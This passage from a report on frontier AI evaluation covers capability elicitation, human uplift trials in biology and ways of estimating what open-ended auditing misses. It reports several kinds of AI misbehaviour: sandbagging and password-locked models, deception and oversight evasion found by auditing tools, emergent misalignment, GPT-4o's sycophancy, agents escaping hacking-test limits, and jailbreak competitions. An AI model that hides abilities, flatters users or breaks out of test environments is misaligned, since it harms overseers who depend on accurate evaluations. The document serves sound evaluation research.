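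In hacking, training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model still solved none of the practice networks without hints. Three other methods added four points at most. The normal model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly. The researchers estimated it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws in private, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

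A quick test would have badly underestimated the model in biology but been about right in hacking. The reason a model fails therefore seems to predict the value of further elicitation better than its score does. Evaluators can expect large gains from fixing a refusal or a missing tool, and smaller gains when a model makes a full attempt with good tools and still makes basic mistakes. However, the hacking result is over a year old, and newer models gain more from long runs.

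### Can elicitation ever give an upper bound?

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded from this work that gpt-oss did not reach the High level for biology or hacking even after the training, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, however thorough the testing, because evaluators have no principled way of telling whether they have drawn out everything the model can do. A new scaffold or training method may always add more, and a model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might even pick up what it lacks while working on it.

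The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because there are two different upper bounds: one on everything the model could ever do, and one on what a particular kind of attacker could get it to do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if they were better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They doubt that evaluators were good enough in 2024, and think it would be especially hard to outdo a government with large resources and secret expertise.

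Developers who rely on training-based elicitation are claiming the narrower bound. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that requires the effort put into elicitation to match what the relevant attackers could manage. The paper gives the policy fairly high marks for this but asks what resources the company assumes attackers have and how much computing it used for training. Without those figures, outsiders can't check whether the company's effort matches the attackers'.

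For the narrower bound to hold, the evaluators must have at least as much skill, money and access to the model as the attackers. The practice tasks they train on must resemble the dangerous task, and they must be able to recognise a good answer from the model. The bound also applies only up to a stated date, because attackers can use methods developed later. These conditions are easiest to meet for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because evaluators can remove its refusals and retrain it, outsiders usually can't, and the developer can test again when methods improve. The developer loses this advantage if someone steals the model, and never had it with gpt-oss, because outsiders can keep retraining an open-weight model for years. OpenAI's study is decent evidence of what a well-funded group could have done with gpt-oss in 2025, but much weaker evidence of what such a group could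 do with it in 2028.

### Models that recognise tests or hold back

Evaluators can estimate an attacker's budget, but a model that acts on its own might use abilities that no human knew how to draw out. It might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. An effort curve can't reveal this by itself, because a model that always holds back produces the same plateau as one that lacks the ability. The 3/n limit fails too, because holding back affects every run.

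Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is over the threshold, and a 20% chance that a model over it would hold back in every test. Even after an unlimited number of failures, the chance that the model is over the threshold would fall only to 7.9%. More runs could not lower it further, but a different method that exposed half of the models that hold back would lower it to 4.1% if the model also failed under that method.

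Further training could reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. A small amount may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has, so a sudden jump in performance after a few examples would be a warning sign. Another would be if the model failed easy dangerous tasks but solved harder, harmless ones of the same kind. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports encouraging results from training models that researchers had built to underperform. But some of these models were "password-locked", meaning that they hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and they may be easier to unlock than a model that deliberately underperforms without having been built to. With ten models and one team of testers, the researchers could not estimate how often the method would work.

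*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that success on a test model that is trivial to unlock shows the weakness of the model rather than the strength of the elicitation method. Researchers need test models that resist elicitation under pressure but still have the capability, because a team can't elicit a capability the model has lost.

Training also has limits. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can't train a model on examples they don't have, such as types of security flaw that no human has discovered. Trial-and-error training can reward only what a model tries, so it can't reinforce a dangerous approach that the model never attempts. For current models and familiar tasks, training is probably the best check available. It becomes less reliable as models' abilities go beyond what people can demonstrate or judge.

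### When to stop

If a model is clearly over the threshold, evaluators can stop, because more elicitation could only confirm the result. If it is below, they need to know which attacker's effort they are trying to match, so before testing they should write down that attacker's money, skill, time and tools, and add a margin for falling prices and better methods.

The evaluators can then keep doubling the budget until no amount that attacker could afford would plausibly bring the score to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the score rose from 38% to 41% when the budget doubled to 50 million tokens. At the same rate, three more doublings would reach 50%, at 400 million tokens and perhaps $80 a run. Almost any attacker could afford that, so the evaluators should keep going. If the last doubling had added only 0.2 points, reaching the threshold would take 45 more doublings, and they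 could stop increasing the budget. They should then try a different kind of method, preferably further training, and accept the result only if that also adds little.

Two shortcuts can lead testers to stop improving elicitation too early. AISI says its optstop tool runs evaluations for longer where uncertainty is high and stops them where estimates are precise or stable. This saves money on measuring a score, but a precise score can still be far below what a better scaffold would produce. Irregular suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. If a $2 run succeeds 20% of the time and a $10 run succeeds 40% of the time, each success costs an average of $10 with the $2 runs and $25 with the $10 runs. But the $10 runs may solve tasks that the $2 runs never do, and an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay more.

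Evaluators should report the budget, scaffold, number of attempts and any further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without those details, a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one way of testing it. The next evaluator can also use them to decide when to reopen the question. Good reasons to reopen it include a new public scaffold that does much better on similar tasks, a large fall in the price of computing, and the theft of a model that outsiders previously couldn't retrain. Evaluators should also look again if they find a fault that stopped runs early, or signs that the model had identified the task as a test. If an ordinary user gets the model to do something that evaluators reported it couldn't do, the evaluators should reopen the question that day.

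## Deciding whether to pay for a human uplift study

Elicitation shows what a model can do when skilled evaluators use it. An uplift study measures how much the model helps the kind of people a threat model describes. Participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the model, and the study compares the two groups' success rates.

A benchmark can't measure uplift because it leaves out the person. A novice may ask the wrong question, miss an error in the answer, or get good advice and then contaminate the sample. A novice can also do better than a benchmark predicts, by questioning the model for hours or checking one model against another. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that tests without people miss harms that emerge over long interactions. A benchmark also has no comparison group, so a high score doesn't show whether a novice would have managed with a search engine.

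*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies that AI improves people's performance, which the evidence doesn't always support. In the largest laboratory trial so far, the group with AI did slightly worse than the control group.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial that CSIS cited, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to produce but not how,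 and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones.

All participants could use the internet. 77 of them, chosen at random, could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had made each one.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, as did five of the 76 without it. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, also gives the success rates for each task:

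| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Core: growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing a virus that can't replicate on its own | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row is not evidence that AI made people worse, because the two rates would have been almost equal if one more person with AI had finished. The finishers also seem to have been unusually able. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about 2% of the internet group would have done both, but 6.6% completed all three core tasks. The result may therefore depend on which group a few talented people happened to be in.

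The other results are more favourable to AI. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Their higher success rate on that task fell just short of statistical significance, although it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who gets far into a task also counts as completing every earlier step. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started and get further.

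Because so few people finished, the researchers afterwards fitted a statistical model that pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. If a novice had a 10% chance of success without AI, the chance with AI would be about 14%, with a 95% range of 7% to 26%. The models of mid-2025 probably helped a little and probably didn't triple a novice's chances, but the trial doesn't rule out a doubling.

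### Why the models didn't help more

Many experts had expected laboratory skill to be the obstacle, and some of the evidence supports this. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI came to see it as less helpful, while the group without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to one. But those who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

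The models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for SecureBio and RAND, used the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to measure how much this mattered.

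In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI who requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made the laboratory work look like the main barrier. But a reanalysis found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the laboratory work could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

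Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a correct plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the AI group's success rate on this task would have been 32% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan in 2025 may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, a developer shouldn't treat the 2025 result as reassurance about a 2026 model.

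### A much larger effect on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models from about the same time. In the study, 57 novices worked on biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and worked through sets of questions, alternating between having AI and only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one coding or other long task, with or without AI.

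The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of the percentage of right answers. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22%.

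Both studies can be right because they measured different kinds of success. At a computer, a participant succeeds by submitting the right answer, which a model can supply. In the laboratory, the participant also had to keep cells alive, handle tiny amounts of liquid and repeat the work until it succeeded. A mistake that loses one mark on a question set could set the laboratory work back by a week. The laboratory study's main measure was also stricter, because it required a participant to complete three difficult tasks instead of giving credit for each one.

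In the computer study, participants with and without AI did about equally well on a long virology task for which the researchers gave them the scientific paper that described the method. AI seems to have been most useful when people had to find the information themselves. Models working alone also often beat novices using models, scoring 49% on a test of molecular biology on which novices with AI scored 25%. A benchmark can therefore overstate what a novice will get from a model, even before any laboratory work begins.

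Zhang and colleagues call it an urgent open question whether their results transfer to the laboratory. Their design is a good way for someone approving tests to find out whether a model can give novices expert-level answers, but it can't establish how many of those novices would then produce anything.

### What a trial costs

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a METR post by Luca Righetti, another of the trial's senior authors. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. For comparison, Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million.

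A benchmark is cheaper to reuse than a human uplift study, but Righetti points out that models overtake the experts on most benchmarks within months. After that, rerunning it cheaply is not much of an advantage.

Righetti thinks the main limit on these studies is staff, not money, and that people who can run the operation well are especially scarce. His team had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit participants and run the laboratory. The next study could reuse much of that work if the same people were still available. A funder would therefore get more from paying a permanent team to run several trials than from giving one-off grants to new teams. AI companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials.

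He also says that letting participants use another model is straightforward because most of the costs are fixed. This is true if the question is how much novices gain from all the leading models together. But a developer that wants to know the effect of its own model needs a group of participants who use only that model, and the group has to be large enough to give a clear answer.

### How many participants are enough

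Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given them 90% power. The actual success rates were so much lower that they later calculated they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

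The sample sizes below come from the standard formula for comparing two percentages, with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. They are not from the trial's paper.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 33% (five times as high) | 35 |
| 6.6% | 21.6% (15 points higher) | 83 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (twice as high) | 320 |
| 6.6% | 9.2% (1.4 times as high) | 1,640 |
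| 50% | 70% (1.4 times as high) | 93 |

A trial the size of Active Site's is therefore about right for detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, but reliably detecting a doubling would take a trial four times as large. At the first trial's average cost of about $12,400 per participant, a trial with 640 people would cost nearly $8 million. The actual cost would be lower because many of the costs are fixed, but the laboratory would also need room for all the participants.

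The last two rows show that a 1.4-fold increase in the success rate is almost impossible to detect when few people succeed, but can be detected with fewer than 100 people per group when half of them do. Researchers can therefore get a clear answer for less money by measuring an intermediate step that about half of the participants reach. But an intermediate step is further from the harm, so someone who grows healthy cells more often with AI may still never produce a virus.

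Low power can make a trial useless for a decision even if the researchers do everything else well. Suppose the harm costs 100 units and the safeguards cost 10, as in the earlier invented example. A developer sees a 30% chance that its model doubles a novice's odds of success, and it treats a doubling as the threshold. If the trial has 36% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm, finding no significant difference lowers the chance of a doubling only to 22%. The developer keeps the safeguards on, as it would have done without the trial. With 80% power, the same finding lowers the chance to 8%, and the developer could leave them off.

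### What the first trial changed

The trial's results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people beforehand: biosecurity experts, virologists, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%.

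The surprise had a modest effect on their view of the danger. Before the results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. A real drop of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of $1 trillion in damage would avert an expected $1 billion, far more than the trial's $1.9 million cost. But the trial changed only the estimate of the risk, so the money was well spent only if the new estimate leads someone to a better decision.

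Righetti also values the trial because it established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. This baseline will make it easier for later researchers to judge whether a success rate of, say, 20% is alarming. It is still rough, because with five successes among 76 people, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 15%.

A second trial could be more informative than the first. The forecasters said that if a repeat with newer models found 25% success with AI and 5% without, their median estimate for the outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. About 50 people per group would be enough to detect a difference that large, but the forecasters don't expect one. Their median forecast for the AI group in a 2026 repeat is 7%, and telling 7% apart from 6.6% would take about 62,000 people per group.

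So the case for repeating the trial depends on the chance that the forecasters are wrong. They might be, because they made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the failures began with bad advice that newer models no longer give. Parry and colleagues themselves mention that models have been improving on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

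Anthropic already applies the safeguards that a large effect would justify, so finding one may not change its decisions. The result could be much more useful to a company about to release an open-weight model, or to a government considering compulsory screening of DNA orders.

### Novices or experts

Novices are the easiest people to study because there are plenty of them and researchers can assume that two random groups of 75 are roughly alike. Helping novices is also how AI could increase the number of capable attackers most. In a country with 50 million adults and 100,000 biologists, if one person in a million wanted to start a pandemic, there would be 50 such people in the general population and probably none among the biologists. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, a biologist who wanted to start a pandemic would have to be about 500 times as likely to succeed as a novice who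 did.

AI may well help people with some training more than it helps novices. A novice's chance of producing a dangerous virus could be close to zero even with AI, whereas someone with years of training might lack only one or two pieces of knowledge. Past attackers have often had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists in its weapons programmes, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to an American biodefence researcher. Trained people are also better at spotting a model's mistakes, so they will probably benefit from a new model before novices do. A developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial could learn of the danger too late.

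Trials with experts would also be more relevant to the decisions that remain open. Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, is about AI replacing rare specialists, and a trial with undergraduates provides almost no evidence of that. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI with experienced biologists. The specialist teams who worked with Mythos 5.2 only wrote plans. Righetti expects expert trials to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define, and the work could be dangerous. He wants researchers to start piloting them now, and Active Site has suggested extending its method to PhD students.

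Experts also differ from one another much more than novices do, so two small random groups could be badly mismatched. One solution is to compare each expert with themselves. Each does one harmless task with AI and another of similar difficulty without it, and half of them start with AI so that practice doesn't favour either condition. This design can also reduce the number of people needed. If an expert's times on two similar tasks typically differ by about 30% for reasons unrelated to AI, around 20 experts would be enough to detect a time saving of 20%. Recruiting 20 virologists would be difficult, but more realistic than recruiting 640.

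Time saved is a weaker measure than success. An expert who finishes a familiar procedure in four days instead of five hasn't done anything new. For CB-2, the trial would need a task that the participants couldn't normally complete without help from another specialist, and designing a harmless one may take months.

### Every six months, continuously, or on a smaller scale

A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it, which is too little time for a trial like Active Site's. Righetti therefore proposes running trials separately from releases, perhaps every six months at first and more often later. Developers would still test each model with benchmarks, and would use the trials to judge how far to trust those benchmarks. If each trial cost as much as Active Site's, two a year would cost nearly $4 million.

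The proposal depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial in October shows that a model released in July was more helpful to attackers than anyone thought, the company can tighten the safeguards if it runs the model itself, but not if people have already downloaded the weights. Righetti adds that the plan also fails if even a few months at the higher risk would be intolerable. The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs a trial before release, or has to judge the model by a trial of others that are at least as capable. Companies also need to have the stronger safeguards ready in advance, because these take months to develop, which is too long to wait once a trial has found a serious danger.

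For periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, Righetti imagines a trial that keeps recruiting people and gives them new models as they come out. Its main advantage is that results for people without AI would accumulate from year to year. If researchers eventually knew the success rate without AI almost exactly, they would need about 30 people using a new model to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, and about 140 to detect a doubling. A laboratory that started 20 people a month on the newest model could enroll the first 30 in six weeks. Each person needs eight weeks to do the work, so an answer would take between three and four months.

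A continuous trial would be faster than a trial every six months, but the laboratory and its staff would have to be available all the time. The old comparison data would also become less reliable if later recruits were more experienced, or if AI-written instructions spread across the ordinary internet. A continuous trial is probably the better choice when new models arrive every few months and a 15-point rise would change a decision. If only a doubling from a low baseline would matter, a continuous trial usually could not keep up with new model releases, and one large trial would be better.

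Smaller studies are better for finding out how AI helps than how much it helps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which ten staff members at Los Alamos, an American national laboratory, tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. None had laboratory experience. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Even if AI made no difference, the AI group would have about a one in four chance of a first-attempt result at least as good as the one it had, so the results provide very little evidence of how much AI helps.

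The observations were more useful. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use video kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The researchers also learned that their task was too easy, because most people could complete it without AI if they got some help. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should aim for detailed descriptions of where people succeed and fail, and that formal statistical tests make little sense when participants differ so much. Their advice against formal tests goes too far for threshold decisions, which need some estimate of the effect's size. But a pilot like this costs far less than discovering halfway through a $1.9 million trial that the task is too easy or too hard.

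Studies of written plans can be large and still finish before a model's release. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, ran one for Amazon on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They set the criteria in advance, including who counted as a non-expert. Some participants planned an attack with a model and others with only the internet, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Graders considered some of the model's instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological attacks. Amazon used the results in deciding on safeguards and release.

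One group in that study wrote a plan without the model and then improved it with the model on a second day. No group spent a second day without the model, so part of any improvement could have come from the extra time. Comparing people who had the model from the start with people who never had it avoids this problem. But like the computer study, that comparison measured what people could write, not what they could make.

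The cheapest option is for a developer to give its new model the questions that participants in Active Site's trial asked in 2025 and have biologists check the answers. If the new model makes the same mistakes as the older models, another full trial would probably produce another ambiguous result. If it gives the right advice where the older models misled participants, the developer has a good reason to pay for a trial with enough participants to measure the effect.

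## Estimating what open-ended exploration would find

Open-ended exploration starts without a list of dangers, so searchers can classify what they find only afterwards. The value of another month of searching depends on what is still undiscovered. Nobody can count that directly, but searchers can measure how often they still find something new and examine how the surprises of 2025 and 2026 were discovered.

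### How people search

The simplest method is to let capable people explore the model with few instructions. Anthropic describes a version in which its researchers imagine a setting where an AI agent's failure could do harm, write a simulation of it, run models in it and read what happened. Earlier work of this kind found models taking harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to see what the agent could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

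Open-ended exploration mainly requires expert time, and developers often allow little of it. Anthropic spent 24 hours on an alignment review of Mythos Preview before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The company was most worried about long jobs on networked systems, which are hard to test in a day.

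Automated auditing replaces much of the expert time with computation. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool in which one AI model simulates the user and the environment while a target model responds. Researchers write a short "seed instruction" saying what to investigate, the tool runs the conversations, and another model scores them. Anthropic has people review the most concerning ones. The pilot used 111 seed instructions on 14 target models and found examples of deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios.

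Petri automates the search, but people still choose what it searches for. *ANCHOR* (2026), which describes a rival auditing method, characterises Petri as a way of testing hypotheses that researchers specify. A seed about blackmail is unlikely to reveal, say, how the model treats passwords it comes across.

Models also notice that the situation is artificial and may behave better as a result. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to prevent this by starting each audit with part of a real coding session. Over 900 audits, models mentioned that they might be in a test no more often than they did in real sessions, although a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The audits tested three models for three kinds of misbehaviour, and a different model was the most prone to each. For example, one was the most likely to misuse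 a colleague's credentials, and another to treat a question as an order. So a thorough search of one model may reveal little about how another misbehaves.

Public competitions buy many attempts for little money. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, has run 19 since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and just over $1 million in prizes, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. That is about 12 cents a conversation, not counting staff and computing. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and got past the models' safeguards 157,308 times. Only 1,179 people succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. Raconteur, a business magazine, describes an earlier set of tests by AISI in which 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Many of those behaviours must involve the same kinds of danger. Gray Swan runs its competitions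 to collect ways of getting past safeguards, so most of what they find is probably a new route to a harm already on the list.

The remaining method is to review what models have done in real use or in earlier tests. After some of its models reached outside systems during cyber tests, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. OpenAI watches its models as they work, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Public collections such as the AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page gather reported cases from many organisations. Reviews show how models behave in real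 conditions, but only after the fact.

### Counting the kinds nobody has seen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they sample insects in a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. Their methods depend mostly on the rare species, because the more species they have caught only once, the more they have probably missed.

Suppose searchers have made 150 findings about a model and sorted them into categories. Twelve categories contain a single finding, six contain two, and the rest contain more. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding opens a new category is the number of categories seen once divided by the number of findings:

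12 ÷ 150 = 8%

The estimate works by setting aside each finding in turn and checking whether it would have been new compared with the other 149. This is true only of findings that are alone in their category, and 12 of the 150 are. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it mostly to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working on the Enigma code, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025). The estimate is fairly rough with so few findings. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 2% to 14%.

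The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, concerns how many categories are still unseen. It squares the number of categories seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice:

12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 12

If the rare categories were all equally rare, and each turned up by chance λ times on average in 150 findings, the number of categories seen twice should be λ/2 times the number seen once. Here it is half, so λ is 1. The number seen once should also be λ times the number never seen, so there should be 12 unseen categories. In practice some categories are rarer than others, and the rarest are the most likely to be missing from the sample, so the true number is probably higher. Statisticians therefore treat Chao1 as a lower bound.

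The two estimates can be combined. If 12 equally rare unseen categories together have an 8% chance of producing the next finding, each accounts for about one finding in 150. Another 150 findings would reveal between seven and eight of them, the next 150 about three, and the 150 after that only one. Exploration would therefore have diminishing returns if the assumptions held. If the unseen categories are rarer than this, fewer would appear at first, leaving more for later. An extension called the Good–Toulmin estimate predicts the results of further searching without assuming equal rarity, but *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) notes that it can give impossible answers when the further search is much larger than the original one.

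### Why the count can mislead

Searches for AI dangers don't meet two assumptions behind these formulas. The first is that every finding is an independent draw from one fixed population, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states in its definition of the Good–Turing estimate. The second is that everyone agrees on what counts as a species.

The searchers define the categories themselves, and their choices affect the estimates. One reviewer might file "praises a bad business plan" and "agrees with a false medical claim" separately, while another might call both flattery. Suppose a reviewer merges eight of the twelve single findings into four pairs, leaving four categories with one finding and ten with two. The estimated chance of finding something new drops from 8% to 2.7%, and the estimated number of unseen categories drops from 12 to less than one, even though the model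 hasn't changed. Because a team could split categories to get more funding for exploration, or a manager could merge them to end it, someone should fix the sorting rules before the search begins.

Searchers also copy each other and reuse their own tricks. In a competition, one person might find a trick that works and use it a hundred times. If 100 of the 150 findings were repeats like these, all in categories that already had several findings, removing them would raise the estimated chance that the next finding is in a new category from 8% (12 of 150) to 24% (12 of 50).

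The population of failures changes with every new model. An 8% estimate from the July model applies only to further searching of that model by the same people with the same tools. A successor that can work alone for a day may have failures that could not have appeared in its predecessor.

The Good–Turing estimate also depends on the search method. If you sample a lake with a wide-meshed net, eventually every haul will contain only familiar fish, and the estimate will approach zero even though the net can't catch the small ones. Likewise, no number of ten-minute conversations can reveal a danger that takes three days of work to appear.

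Finally, the count doesn't measure severity. Suppose the 150 findings fall into 40 categories, only one of them serious enough to delay a release. If new categories are no more likely to be serious than old ones, the chance that the next finding opens a serious new category is 8% × 1/40, or 0.2%. At that rate, it would take about 500 more findings on average to get one, and more as new categories become rarer. The assumption about seriousness could be wrong in either direction. Rare categories may be odd and harmless, or they may include the dangers that appear only when a capable model has an unusual opportunity.

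The count is still worth keeping, mainly to compare one month of the same search with another. To measure how much a search misses, researchers can plant behaviours and see whether the searchers find them. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. If an auditing agent found the planted behaviour in 40 of them, its developer would know that it misses more than a quarter of dangers like these. The success of auditing tools varied greatly with how the target model was trained, and some models readily disclosed their behaviour when asked. A dangerous model that was good at hiding its behaviour might not, so results on planted behaviours are probably optimistic.

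Two teams can also search separately and compare lists. If one finds 20 categories, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the second team has found 60% of what the first found. If the second team has also found 60% of all categories, the total is 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25, of which the two teams together have found 23. But teams with the same training tend to overlook the same categories, which makes the estimate too low.

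### How the surprises came to light

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, reported a well-known surprise that the team found by accident while studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave sinister answers about a fifth of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. A comparison model trained on the same flawed code, but with users requesting it for a computer security class, behaved normally. Neither tests for listed dangers nor a model release revealed the effect. The discovery counts as exploration, but of a kind that is hard to commission. People probing the ordinary GPT-4o could not have found the effect, because it appeared only after the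 extra training.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the release exposed the new version's sycophancy: it flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and that its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because these results were favourable. Exploration had produced a warning, but it didn't prevent the release because nobody had decided how to respond to such warnings.

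The same thing happened on a smaller scale with Mythos Preview during internal use, which is a kind of release with fewer people at risk. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that the most concerning behaviours appeared only after the 24-hour review, when Anthropic's staff were using the model and the company was monitoring it.

The cyber cases of 2026 are harder to classify. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of hacking ability, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists it among several incidents in which models exceeded the intended limits of such tests. According to KEYT, an American television station, OpenAI's agents had started working their way out in May and went undetected for some time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic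 to check its own records. Anthropic's four incidents all involved tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected Claude to the internet while telling it that it was in a simulation without internet access. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about another incident involving OpenAI's models in hacking tests. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed undesired behaviour by agents.

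| Surprise | Where it happened | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Research on another question | Researchers read odd answers |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Public release | Users complained; testers had felt uneasy earlier |
| Mythos Preview's worst behaviours | Internal use | Monitoring |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Tests of hacking ability | Review of old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
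| AISI's incident | Test of hacking ability | A general security alarm |

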